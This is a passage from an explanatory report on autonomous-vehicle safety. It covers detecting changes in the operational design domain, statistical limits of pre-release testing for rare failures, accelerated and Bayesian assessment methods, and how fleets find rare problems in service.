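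As with ODD exits, real changes are so rare that most alarms would be false. At the average rate, five or six of 100,000 squares would have changed. A detector with these error rates, checking each square once, would find about three of them and raise about 34,000 false alarms. Combining checks from many cars helps only to a limited extent. After 30 passes, a changed place would have triggered about 15 alarms and an unchanged place about 10, and random variation would often make the two hard to tell apart. Newer detectors may do better, but *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also calls the reliable detection of every local change an open problem.

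### Confirming a change with many cars

Traffic signs are easier, because each has a distinctive shape and a single position. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet, 2026) describes how a fleet could confirm a changed sign. When one car reports a mismatch, a central server sends a "job request" to every car that enters that section of the map. Those cars upload what they detect, and the server groups the detections by sign type and then by position. Once the estimated quality is high enough, the server sends the new map to the fleet and ends the request.

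The researchers simulated this on a real 1.2 km stretch of city road with 33 signs. Each simulated camera missed about 10% of signs and misread about 5%. They scored the resulting map with the F1 measure, which is 1 only if the map contains every real sign and no false ones. The score rose from about 0.75 with five cars to 0.95 with more than 25. Beyond about 30 cars, only the accuracy of the sign positions kept improving. With 50 cars, grouping by type first recovered 88% of the signs, compared with 64% without that step. City poles often carry several signs, and the software merged them when it didn't group by type first.

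The fleet would make 30 passes in three days on a road it uses ten times a day, but would need 15 weeks on a side street it uses twice a week. The simulation also made each car miss signs at random, so more passes always helped, but if a tree hides a sign, every car will miss it. The process also begins only after a car has noticed a mismatch.

Processing the reports can be fast. *PGU-Decoder* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes software that Amap, Alibaba's map service, uses in more than 360 Chinese cities. The software works out how roads connect inside junctions, where lanes merge or split, and which side of a lane line a car may drive on. Amap's updates went from weekly to hourly, and people now review 3% to 7% of the outputs instead of all of them. In recent samples, 98.4% of junctions were completely right. If that rate held for all 2.31 million junctions in the system, about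 37,000 would contain an error.

These figures measure how well the software interprets road geometry that other systems supply, not how soon Amap learns that a street has changed. Even with hourly updates, the map can show an old layout for weeks if no vehicle has reported the new one.

### Road works

Lambert and Hays argue that cars should handle temporary lanes, cones and barriers with their onboard detection instead of relying on the map. Public data can give the cars some warning. In the United States, road agencies can publish planned road work in a common format called the Work Zone Data Exchange, which covers the location, dates and lanes affected. A robotaxi operator can load this feed into its routing software to keep cars off those roads.

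The six cars that entered freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026 drove into planned works, which a work-zone feed can list in advance. But such a feed largely describes plans, and crews start late, finish early or move their cones during the night. Emergency repairs may not appear in it until work has begun. An operator can therefore use the feed to avoid listed roads but can't assume that unlisted roads are clear.

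### Measuring the fit between the domain and the world

In 2020, Koopman proposed metrics for the ODD itself. One is coverage, the share of the described conditions that testing and simulation have exercised. These conditions include details as small as whether the trees have leaves, which can affect how a car locates itself with lidar. Another metric is how often vehicles leave the ODD, both in testing and in service. If that rate rises in a city where the specification hasn't changed, the city has probably changed, though one bad winter could also raise the rate.

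Another metric is the share of exits from the operational design domain that the car detects. The car's log doesn't include the exits it missed, so Koopman suggests looking for them during incident investigations. If a fleet detects 190 exits and investigators find 10 more, the measured detection rate is 95%. But if the fleet also missed 100 exits that led to no incident, those go uncounted and the true rate is 63%. The measured rate is therefore best read as an upper limit.

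The last metric concerns the quality of the description, judged by how often failures trace back to something that it lacks. Each type of failure has an ordinary explanation and another that points to the ODD:

| What failed | Ordinary explanation | Possible gap in the description |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Weak training | A new clothing style or type of vehicle |
| Prediction of others' movements | Fault in the prediction software | A missing class of road user, such as runners in formation |
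| Planning | Software bug | An informal local driving custom |
| Vehicle motion | Fault in the motion system | A missing road surface, such as cobblestones |

Koopman sets no thresholds for these metrics. The last one also depends on judgement, because investigators can easily record a missing category as weak training, and then the description never improves.

### Tracing a change to the work it affects

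Once a developer knows something has changed, it has to decide which safety work to redo. Redoing all of it for every new junction would be too expensive, and guessing is risky, so developers usually keep a record of what depends on what, which is called *traceability*. One criterion for a formal ODD in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) is that engineers can trace each requirement back to its source and forward to whatever they derived from it. They should also analyse how an update affects safety and compliance before making it.

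The links begin with the hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong and why. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) formally relates each event in a causal chain to the ODD attributes under which it can happen. Fraunhofer IESE links elements of the environment to hazard analyses, safety requirements and fault trees (diagrams that break a failure down into its possible causes). A program in its prototype follows the links from a changed element and lists the requirements that need attention.

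The links can also pass through general concepts. Fraunhofer IESE's example is "Humans at Risk", which could cover both a warehouse worker and a pedestrian. Engineers moving a vehicle from a warehouse to a street can then find the earlier work on protecting people and check whether it still holds.

It is difficult to choose how detailed the attributes should be, and Fraunhofer IESE reports finding no guidance on it. If hundreds of tests link to the single attribute "pedestrian", any change involving pedestrians puts all of them on the list of tests to repeat. With thousands of narrow attributes, engineers will forget some links, and they can't distinguish a test with a missing link from one that doesn't need repeating. Fraunhofer IESE sells this method as a service and gives no figures for the work it saves.

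Learned software weakens the method further, because retraining can alter behaviour in conditions unrelated to the change. A developer that retrains its software therefore also needs broader tests for regressions, which are new faults in previously correct behaviour.

### An example: a new type of tram stop

Suppose a city where the imaginary taxi operates has always had tram stops with separate platforms. The city now builds stops where the car lane rises to pavement height and passengers cross it to reach the tram. Drivers must wait behind the stop while the tram's doors are open.

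The developer might learn of this from the city's announcement, from cars whose sensors disagree with the map, or from a car that brakes hard for a passenger. An engineer then adds "raised-lane stop" to the taxonomy as a new value of the attribute "tram stop" and follows the links:

| Linked item | What it assumed | What needs doing |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Passengers wait on a platform beside the lane | Mark the raised section and the place to wait |
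| ODD specification | All tram stops permitted | Exclude the new type until the tests are complete |
| Hazard analysis | People enter the lane mostly at crossings | Add passengers stepping out along the whole length of a tram |
| Training data | A kerb separates the lane from the pavement | Collect examples by day, at night, in rain and with crowds |
| Scenarios and tests | A stopped tram doesn't block the car lane | Test open doors, closing doors and a late runner |
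| Safety argument | Evidence on yielding comes from crossings | Add evidence from the new stops, or limit the claim |

Tests of freeway merging have no link to tram stops, so they aren't on the list. They would still belong in a general regression check if the developer retrained the software.

How the developer classifies this change depends on what its specification said about tram stops. If the specification permitted all tram stops, the change falls within the domain. If it permitted only stops with platforms, the new stop is outside the domain, and the developer would have to widen the domain to serve that street. If it didn't mention tram stops, it was incomplete. A monitor that allows whatever the specification omits would then have let the taxi drive through on the first day, and the engineer would have had no attribute whose links could be followed.

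### Finding what nobody described

Traceability and metrics only work on conditions that somebody has named. When the taxonomy has no entry for tram stops, problems at the new ones appear in the records as scattered failures, such as a late reaction to a pedestrian, a wrongly placed road edge or a car that passed a stopped tram. Each looks like an ordinary fault until an analyst maps them and notices that they all happened at the same few stops. The analyst can then name the category, and engineers can search older recordings for more examples.

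This method is a partial answer because it depends on several failures occurring and on someone doubting the easy explanation. Weyns and Andersson outline a system that would detect unfamiliar conditions and extend its own operational design domain (ODD) to cover them, but they call parts of the design speculative.

A taxonomy can also have gaps when no category is missing. Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole. In the first scene, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and go. In the second, it has to wait until the worker turns the sign. A taxonomy that lists people, poles and stop signs might still not distinguish the scenes, because they differ in whether the pole is fixed in the ground. ISO 34503 has a section on expressing relationships between attributes, but an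 engineer has to know that a relationship matters before writing it down.

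## Why rare problems survive testing before release

Failures usually reveal the gaps in an ODD specification, but a test programme only catches failures that happen while it runs. Simple statistics give a good idea of how many dangerous situations it will miss.

### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose that some event, such as a fatal crash, happens at an average rate of $\lambda$ per mile, and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect any other. The chance of driving $n$ miles without the event is

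$$P(\text{no event in } n \text{ miles}) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

where $e$ is the constant 2.718. If test cars have driven $n$ clean miles, the usual way to limit $\lambda$ is to find the rate at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance. Setting $e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05$ gives

$$\lambda_{\text{upper}} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a problem does not occur in 5 million miles of testing, the 95% upper limit on its rate is one event per 1.7 million miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, roughly what Waymo's fleet drives now, would encounter a problem that frequent more than twice a week.

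*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this reasoning to road deaths. Its benchmark is the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so $\lambda = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ per mile. Dividing 3 by this rate gives the required distance, about 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

That figure is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. After one death, the upper limit rises to about $4.7/n$ and the required distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a developer would need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the death rate to within 20%. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Testing for more frequent events takes far less driving. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles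 without an injury would be enough.

In the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Chambers (2025) quotes Derek Jones, a software researcher, who calls Kalra and Paddock's figure of 400 years "just silly" because nobody is limited to 100 cars. A larger fleet does shorten the time. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo's fleet covers 275 million miles in about 17 months, although 8.8 billion would still take 44 years. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, replies in the thread that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can show before anyone allows mass operation. A large commercial fleet can supply the miles only after that decision.

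### One problem, in testing and in service

Consider a problem that comes up once in 20 million miles on average. The chance that it appears at least once in 5 million test miles is

$$1 - e^{-5/20} \approx 22\%$$

so it will probably stay hidden. In a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, it will appear about every five weeks. For a 95% chance of seeing it before release, the developer would have to drive 60 million test miles, which the fleet covers in 15 weeks.

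If the software contains ten such problems, testing will find two of them on average. The fleet will then encounter one of the other eight every four or five days.

The chance of finding a problem in testing depends on how often the car fails, which may be much less often than the situation occurs. Suppose the car handles the situation correctly nine times in ten. The failure then occurs once in 200 million miles and has a 2.5% chance of appearing in testing. Test engineers may see the car handle the situation correctly and move on, even though the fleet would still fail about once a year.

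### When there are many rare problems

A developer can fix problems as testing reveals them, so the question becomes how much danger remains after all the fixes. Suppose situations that the software can't handle come in many types, and type $i$ occurs at rate $\lambda_i$ per mile. Suppose also that engineers fix each type the first time they see it, and that the fix always works and breaks nothing else. After $m$ test miles, type $i$ is still unseen with probability $e^{-\lambda_i m}$. The expected rate of unhandled situations is then

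$$r(m) = \sum_i \lambda_i \, e^{-\lambda_i m}$$

In each of two hypothetical worlds, an untested car would meet one surprise every 100,000 miles. The first world has 100 types of surprise, each occurring once in 10 million miles. The second has 100,000 types, each occurring once in 10 billion miles. After 50 million test miles, $\lambda_i m$ is 5 in the first world, and the fixes have removed 99.3% of the original rate of surprises. In the second, $\lambda_i m$ is 0.005, and the fixes have removed 0.5%.

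Engineers in the world with 100,000 types would have had to find and fix about 499 of them to get this result, compared with 99 in the other world. The number of problems fixed is therefore a poor measure of how safe a car has become.

The real world probably has both common and very rare types. The last column of this table assumes that 50 common types cause half of the surprises and 50,000 rare ones cause the rest:

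| Test miles | Miles per surprise, 100 types | Miles per surprise, 100,000 types | Miles per surprise, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 million | 272,000 | 100,100 | 146,000 |
| 50 million | 14.8 million | 100,500 | 200,000 |
| 500 million | Practically no surprises left | 105,000 | 210,000 |

In the mixed world, the first 50 million miles make the car twice as good, and progress looks steady, but the next 450 million improve it by about 5%.

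Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, describes a limit on testing that he calls the "heavy tail testing ceiling". In his example, testers drive a billion miles and meet one surprise per million miles. If there are 100 types of surprise, they see each type about ten times and can hope to fix them all. If there are 100,000 types, they see only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to just 1.01 million. An accompanying post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, concludes that simply driving, failing and fixing might never reach acceptable safety if the tail is heavy enough. Koopman didn't claim to know that it is, and his slide describing the real world as a heavy tail has a question mark after the words.

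*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence from ordinary software. In Edward Adams's study of large IBM systems, more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing one of these barely improves reliability, while fixing a "5-year bug" improves it a lot. But in a fleet of 5,000 cars running continuously, a 5,000-year bug would cause a failure about once a year.

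The formula is also optimistic, because a fix may fail or cause a regression. Koopman warns that retraining doesn't always cure a learned fault.

### Rare objects and rare combinations

Many edge cases contain nothing strange. If each had to involve a strange object, the figure of 100,000 types of dangerous surprise would probably be implausible. Koopman distinguishes things that are missing from the training data, such as a stop sign for crossing fighter jets at a naval air station, from new combinations of things that the software recognizes well. Officers, traffic and blocked views are all common, but they formed a new combination when something briefly hid a police officer from a Waymo car.

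A combination of common circumstances quickly becomes rare as more are added. If six circumstances, such as rain, darkness or a double-parked van, each apply to one mile in twenty, independently of the others, all six coincide in one mile out of $20^6$, or 64 million. A developer with 5 million test miles would most likely never see this combination, while the deployed fleet, driving about 4 million miles a week, would meet it about every 16 weeks.

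Thirty such circumstances can form 593,775 sets of six. Each set is as rare as any other, but exactly six circumstances would coincide in about one mile in 370. Ordinary circumstances alone can therefore produce a heavy tail of rare situations. Real circumstances are not independent, however, since rain and darkness also bring heavier traffic or emptier pavements. Most of the combinations are harmless, but nobody knows how many change what a car should do.

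Developers can list rare objects, such as fallen ladders and escaped horses, and collect pictures of them or place them in a simulator. A detector for unfamiliar things also has a fair chance of noticing a horse. Rare combinations are harder to catch because each part may be familiar, and engineers who try to list the combinations soon have more than they can test.

Other conditions lie between familiar ones. Koopman describes a car trained on dry roads and on wet roads that comes to a damp road after rain. The software may wrongly treat the surface as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen road, by contrast, lies far outside both sets of data. Koopman counts both the damp road and the frozen road as edge cases because he defines the term by what is under-represented in training, not by what people find unusual.

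### Estimating what nobody has seen

A developer can't list the unseen types of problem but can estimate how often they will occur from the number of types that have appeared exactly once. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this method at Bletchley Park in the 1940s (*Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem*, 2023).

The formula for the remaining rate explains why this works. In $m$ miles, type $i$ appears exactly once with probability $\lambda_i m \, e^{-\lambda_i m}$. Adding this up over all types gives the expected number of types seen once, $f_1$:

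$$\mathbb{E}[f_1] = \sum_i \lambda_i m \, e^{-\lambda_i m} = m \, r(m)$$

So $f_1/m$ estimates the rate at which new types will keep appearing. If the log contains $N$ surprising events in total, including repeats of types that engineers have already fixed, the chance that the next event is of a new type is about

$$\frac{f_1}{N}$$

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new type is the share of logged events whose type has appeared only once. Suppose a log of 50 million miles holds about 500 events. If there are 100 equally likely types, only three or four of those events would be of a type seen once, so the estimate is about 0.7%. If there are 100,000 equally likely types, nearly all of the events would be of a type seen once, and the estimate is 99.5%. The developer doesn't know how many types there are, but can tell these two cases apart by the share of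 repeats in the log.

As a more realistic example, suppose that 5 million test miles produce 200 surprising events, and 60 of them are each the only one of their type. About 30% of future surprises will be of a new type, with one appearing about every 83,000 miles. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would at first encounter about 48 new types a week. Some developers could use the rate at which new dangerous scenarios appear as a criterion for release.

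The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a type. If "pedestrian in the road" is one type, it soon repeats and the tail looks short, but almost every event is unique if engineers also record the light, the weather and the pedestrian's clothing. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) measured this effect in data from wearable motion sensors. Describing each recording by activity alone gave 14 states, and adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78. The share of the data in poorly covered states rose with each refinement. With a still finer description, about 95% of the data lay in states with fewer than five examples.

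Pal and colleagues found the same 95% in a set of 275 hospital admissions. Both datasets are small and neither involves vehicles, so the percentage shouldn't be applied to driving. Their calculation also weights each state by its share of the recorded sample, so unrecorded states get a weight of zero. But a robotaxi developer faces the same difficulty in choosing types.

Good–Turing also estimates only the total probability of unseen types. It does not show which types are missing or how severe they are, and *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes that most later theory has concerned the total too. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each state by its consequences, but this would require estimating the consequences of states that are missing from the data.

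A related method assesses whether a dataset contains every scenario category down to a given frequency. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) treats categories of traffic scenario like the cards in a collector's album and calculates how many samples are needed to complete the set. A developer needs about 3,000 scenarios for a 95% chance of seeing one particular category that makes up a thousandth of all scenarios. To be 95% confident of having seen every category at least this common, the developer needs no more than about 9,900, based on a simple upper bound.

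This check is useful for common scenario types, but it does not cover types that occur less often than the chosen frequency. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) points out that it is always possible to find another type in the real world.

### The curse of rarity

Rare situations are also hard to learn from. Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that dangerous events are so rare, and depend on so many variables, that most driving data contains almost no information about them. They call this the "curse of rarity".

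A neural network learns by taking a batch of examples, calculating how each would change its internal settings, and averaging the results. If one example in a million is safety-critical, a batch of 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of containing none. When a critical example does turn up, it can pull the average sharply in one direction. Liu and Feng measure rarity as

$$r = -\log_{10} P(B)$$

where $P(B)$ is the share of critical examples in the data, so one in a million gives $r = 6$. They compare the ordinary average with one that uses only the critical examples and sets the contribution of all others to zero. If the ordinary examples cancel out on average, and critical examples are no larger in their typical effect, the variance of the ordinary average is at least $10^r$ times as large. For one critical example in a million, that is a factor of a million. Liu and Feng expect these assumptions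 to hold best early in training.

Common remedies for unbalanced data, such as showing the model rare classes more often, work when common examples outnumber rare ones by up to about 1,000 to 1. In safety-critical driving, the ratio often exceeds a million to one. The imbalance also grows as the car improves, because a better car produces fewer dangerous events to learn from.

Training only on the dangerous events would help, but engineers first have to decide which those are. In an earlier version, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) explain that the data should include near misses as well as crashes, so that the software learns what worked and what failed. They also see promise in models that can reason about unfamiliar scenes, and in driving more defensively so that fewer dangerous situations arise.

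They argue that it is not essential whether the distribution has a long tail, which seems to contradict Koopman. They are right about learning or measuring one particular rare event, since only its own rate matters. But the shape of the distribution matters a great deal to a developer who finds problems and fixes them. The worlds with 100 and 100,000 types of problem start with the same total rate, but after the developer fixes the problems found, their rates differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

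### Accelerated testing

Developers can stage dangerous situations on a test track or in simulation rather than wait for them to occur. The industry calls this scenario-based testing. Whether it finds more faults than ordinary driving depends on where the faults are. Zhao and colleagues compare the two approaches with the same number of tests and find that neither always finds more faults.

Suppose a developer divides all driving into 100 categories and runs 100 staged tests in each. If one category makes up 1 in 10,000 real situations and the car fails in 5% of that category's situations, the staged tests have an over 99% chance of finding the fault, while 10,000 situations from ordinary driving have a 5% chance. If the category instead makes up a tenth of all driving and the car fails in 1 of every 1,000 of its situations, ordinary driving has a 63% chance of finding the fault and the staged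 tests have about a 10% chance. Staged tests also miss any fault that occurs only in a category the developer didn't list.

A more mathematical approach is *importance sampling*. The simulator makes dangerous behaviour far more common than it is in reality, and a correction then restores the true proportions:

$$P(\text{crash}) = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{crash}}(X)\,\frac{p(X)}{q(X)}\right]$$

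Here $X$ is one simulated encounter, $p(X)$ is its probability in real traffic, and $q(X)$ is its probability in the simulator. The term $\mathbf{1}_{\text{crash}}(X)$ is 1 if the encounter ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}_q$ is the average over the simulated encounters.

Suppose the car ahead brakes extremely hard in one encounter out of 100,000, and the simulator raises this to one in ten. Each resulting crash counts as 1/10,000 of a crash. If 1,000 simulated encounters produce 20 crashes, the estimated crash probability is 2 in a million. An unmodified simulation would need about 500,000 encounters to produce one crash.

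*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation* (O'Kelly et al., 2018) applied an adaptive version of this method to a complete driving system in a highway scenario. The adaptive version was 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary random simulation. It was also 10 to 300 times faster per processor than real-world testing, so 100 processors would make it 1,000 to 30,000 times faster.

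Liu and Feng caution that importance sampling can become very inefficient as the number of variables grows, because the corrections vary so widely that a few simulated encounters dominate the result. Many accelerated tests therefore cover only short scenes with a few moving objects. Liu and Feng's group trains the simulated traffic to act dangerously only at moments that matter, which reduces the variance considerably.

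The harder problem is getting $p(X)$ right. If drivers actually brake that hard once in 10,000 encounters, the true crash probability in the example is ten times the estimate. Running more simulations would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, measured how far off such models can be. They predicted the acceleration of human-driven and automated vehicles from moment to moment, then counted how often the real value was more than five predicted standard deviations from the prediction. The usual assumption, a bell curve, understated this frequency by a factor of about 70,000 on average, while a curve with a much heavier tail came within about 12%.

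The factor of 70,000 is probably exaggerated. If the comparison used a standard bell curve, about 4% of accelerations were beyond five predicted standard deviations, which suggests that the predicted standard deviations were too small. Still, a simulator built on the bell curve would leave out much of the harsh braking that accelerated testing is meant to examine.

Zhao and colleagues split the gap between a simulated and a real-world estimate into three parts: random error in the simulated sample, random error in the road sample, and the simulator's own bias. Running more simulations reduces only the first. In their hypothetical example, 17 of 500 road scenarios end in a near miss, or 3.4%, compared with 2.25% in simulation. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios doesn't bring the two estimates close enough to pass their test, but improving the simulator does. They then run 50,000 simulated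 scenarios and get a 95% interval of 2.7% to 3.0%. This interval is for the simulator's near-miss rate, and the road estimate of 3.4% lies outside it.

A simulator can reproduce known traffic perfectly and still lack a raised tram stop or a hidden police officer. Accelerated testing makes rare events more frequent only if the model can generate them.

### Old miles and new software

All of these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Koopman (2025) argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update or change in the environment could invalidate earlier experience, and updates may come weekly. He adds that human crash rates vary widely with conditions, so a company can choose a flattering benchmark. A good average can also hide concentrations of risk, for instance if the car is safer overall but more dangerous to one group of people.

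Taken literally, the objection about updates means that only miles driven by the current software count as evidence of its safety. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks, each version drives 24 million miles. Even if nobody dies, the 95% upper limit on the current version's death rate never falls below 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than eleven times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The company could drive for decades without a death and still be unable to show that its current software is as safe as a human driver.

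Fixed test sets also become less reliable as developers update the software. *Efficient Black box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* warns that repeatedly testing new versions on the same scenarios leads to overfitting and false confidence, because the software improves on those scenarios while its weaknesses shift to others.

Strigini agrees that the assumption of no change is normally wrong but defends the calculation in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* as a check on excessive claims. If a company has too few miles even when all of them count, it also has too few when some don't. However, discarding all the old miles after a small update would be too strict, since most of the car's behaviour is probably unchanged. It is hard to decide how much the old evidence should still count.

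Strigini and his co-workers have a method for estimating failure rates from test results, called *conservative Bayesian inference*. Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates it with the test results. Few people can justify a complete set of starting probabilities, so the conservative version requires only one or two beliefs. It then uses the starting probabilities that fit those beliefs and give the least favourable answer.

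Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to the fatality benchmark $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ per mile. Let $\theta$ be the assessor's confidence, before any road testing, that the car meets an engineering goal $\varepsilon$ of one hundredth of that rate. In the worst case that fits this belief, the car either just meets the goal or is just worse than the benchmark. After $n$ miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as the benchmark is approximately

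$$\frac{\theta \, e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta \, e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)\, e^{-pn}}$$

If the assessor's starting belief, $\theta$, is 90%, reaching 95% confidence takes 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If $\theta$ is 10%, it takes 476 million. A strong starting belief needs to be justified, for example by a simple backup system that engineers have checked thoroughly by conventional means. The formula reduces the required mileage just as much for a company that feels confident without such justification.

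The same method can handle an update. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles without a death, and engineers are confident to some degree that the new version is no worse:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 4 million miles a week, 19 million miles take nearly five weeks and 170 million take ten months. With 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did from the start. Zhao and colleagues explain this seemingly absurd result by the different starting assumptions. The calculation for the old version began with 90% confidence that it met a very ambitious goal, while the calculation for the new version begins only with the assurance that it is probably no worse than the old one. The same figures apply to moving unchanged software to a new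 city.

These results also depend on each mile being an independent test. Thousands of trips along the same sunny streets may repeat nearly the same test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if an assessor doubts this independence even a little, additional failure-free miles eventually reduce confidence, because a very long run without failures begins to suggest that the miles were too much alike.

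No realistic amount of testing before release can settle whether an autonomous vehicle is safe enough, so some of the evidence has to come from service. According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), the expected risk at release may be acceptable while the error bars still include unacceptable outcomes. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, summarise a proposal called "confidence bootstrapping" that limits exposure to this risk. The developer shows that a small fleet will probably get through a short coming period without a failure, rather than proving that a car is safe for its whole life. If the fleet does so, the added evidence justifies a larger fleet or a longer period.

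This works only if the records are detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a safety monitor that made 50,000 decisions, with two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", the number of missed dangers could be anything from zero to four. They found that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such coarse data even when they try to use it cautiously.

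## How rare problems are found in a working fleet

A fleet's miles are useful as evidence only if the developer notices when a car does something wrong. *An Industrial Experience Report about Challenges from Continuous Monitoring, Improvement, and Deployment* (Nouri, Berger and Törner, 2022) points out that ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without any component failing, requires developers to have field monitoring in place before release. Once the cars are in service, analysts have to pick out the events that matter, search for similar ones, estimate how often they happen and judge how dangerous they are.

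### Where events come from

Most recordings come from the cars. A car can save one whenever it brakes hard, passes close to another road user or gets conflicting results from two components, for instance if the camera software detects a pedestrian and the lidar software doesn't. It can also save one when another road user moves very differently than the software predicted. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a dedicated team at BMW that works around the clock to analyse every minimal risk manoeuvre in the fleet, because the company considers frequent manoeuvres of this kind relevant to safety.

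Sensitive triggers can produce more recordings than people can watch. If a hard-braking trigger saved one recording every 500 miles, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would produce 8,000 of them. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 33 people working full time. Software therefore has to sort the recordings first, and people may never see an event it ranks too low.

Records of requests for remote help also show which situations the software couldn't resolve. The remote agent's answer may be wrong, though, and a log that shows only whether somebody answered would list the request as resolved. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin sent a remote agent a question about whether a school bus had active signals. The agent answered no, and the car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator,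 describes the case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

Other reports come from outside the company. NHTSA listed many of these sources in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses. It wanted separate counts of complaints, field reports, crash reports, damage claims, lawsuits, and citations or letters from police and school districts. It also asked how Waymo had first learned of each incident. Each source has its own blind spots:

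| Source | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | Hard braking, near misses, conflicting components | Smooth but wrong driving |
| Request for remote help | Situations the software rated as uncertain | Errors made with high confidence |
| Rider's report | Frightening or strange rides | Anything an empty car does |
| Police report or citation | Clear breaches of traffic law | Breaches that no officer or camera sees |
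| Camera owned by others | Events near the camera | Events everywhere else |
| News report | Striking events, especially with video | Events that look ordinary |

### Searching the logs

A single event shows that a problem can occur, but not how often. Analysts therefore search recordings for similar events, such as every time a car moved while a school bus within 30 metres had its stop arm out. A narrow search misses variants of the problem, so it makes sense to start with a broad one and use people or slower, more accurate software to filter out the many harmless scenes it returns. Analysts can then see whether the remaining events share a place, a type of weather or a software version.

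It can be hard to tell whether a search result is really a failure. Salako and Muhammad describe how to do this for a safety monitor, a program that checks each manoeuvre planned by the driving software and either allows it or intervenes. Ideally, the log contains all the monitor's decisions, with the software version, the sensor data and tags for the conditions. An assessor selects one set of conditions, such as dry city junctions with traffic lights, in daylight, at 10 to 15 metres per second. The assessor then works out what the monitor should have done each time.

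When the monitor allows a manoeuvre, the rest of the recording often shows whether that was safe. An intervention changes what happens next, so a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that braking was necessary. To find out, engineers have to simulate the drive without the intervention, including how other road users might have reacted, and the result depends on their model. In Salako and Muhammad's invented log, the monitor intervenes unnecessarily 22.4 metres from an object and, two decisions later, fails to intervene at 20.9 metres.

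Logs that don't distinguish these two types of failure can make an assessment too optimistic, and the study calculates by how much. Its assessor wants to be 95% confident that the monitor's failure rate is below some limit, and starts out 90% confident that the monitor meets a target of about one failure in 9 billion decisions. The monitor makes about 900 billion decisions without a failure and then fails once. The number of further failure-free decisions that would restore the assessor's confidence depends on what the assessor knows:

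| What the assessor knows | Further decisions needed |
|---|---|
| Only that a failure occurred | About 10 billion |
| The type of failure, and that each type has at least some tiny probability | About 10 trillion |
| The type of failure, but no minimum probability for each type | No number is enough |

If 4,000 cars each drove 12 hours a day and each car's monitor made ten decisions a second, the fleet would make 10 billion decisions in about six days and 10 trillion in nearly 16 years.

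The gap exists because a cautious assessor must consider that good monitors might almost never miss a danger. If so, a single miss is strong evidence that this monitor is bad and that its long run of successes was mostly luck. An assessor who knows only that "a failure" occurred can't draw that conclusion.

If there have been no failures, not knowing their types makes no difference. When failures have occurred but their types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest result. Their study doesn't cover mislabelled failures, and its reliability targets are only illustrative.

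### Estimating how often and how bad

A count of failures is hard to interpret without the number of times a failure could have happened, so NHTSA also asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. A raw count would rise when schools reopen after the summer, even if the cars drove as before.

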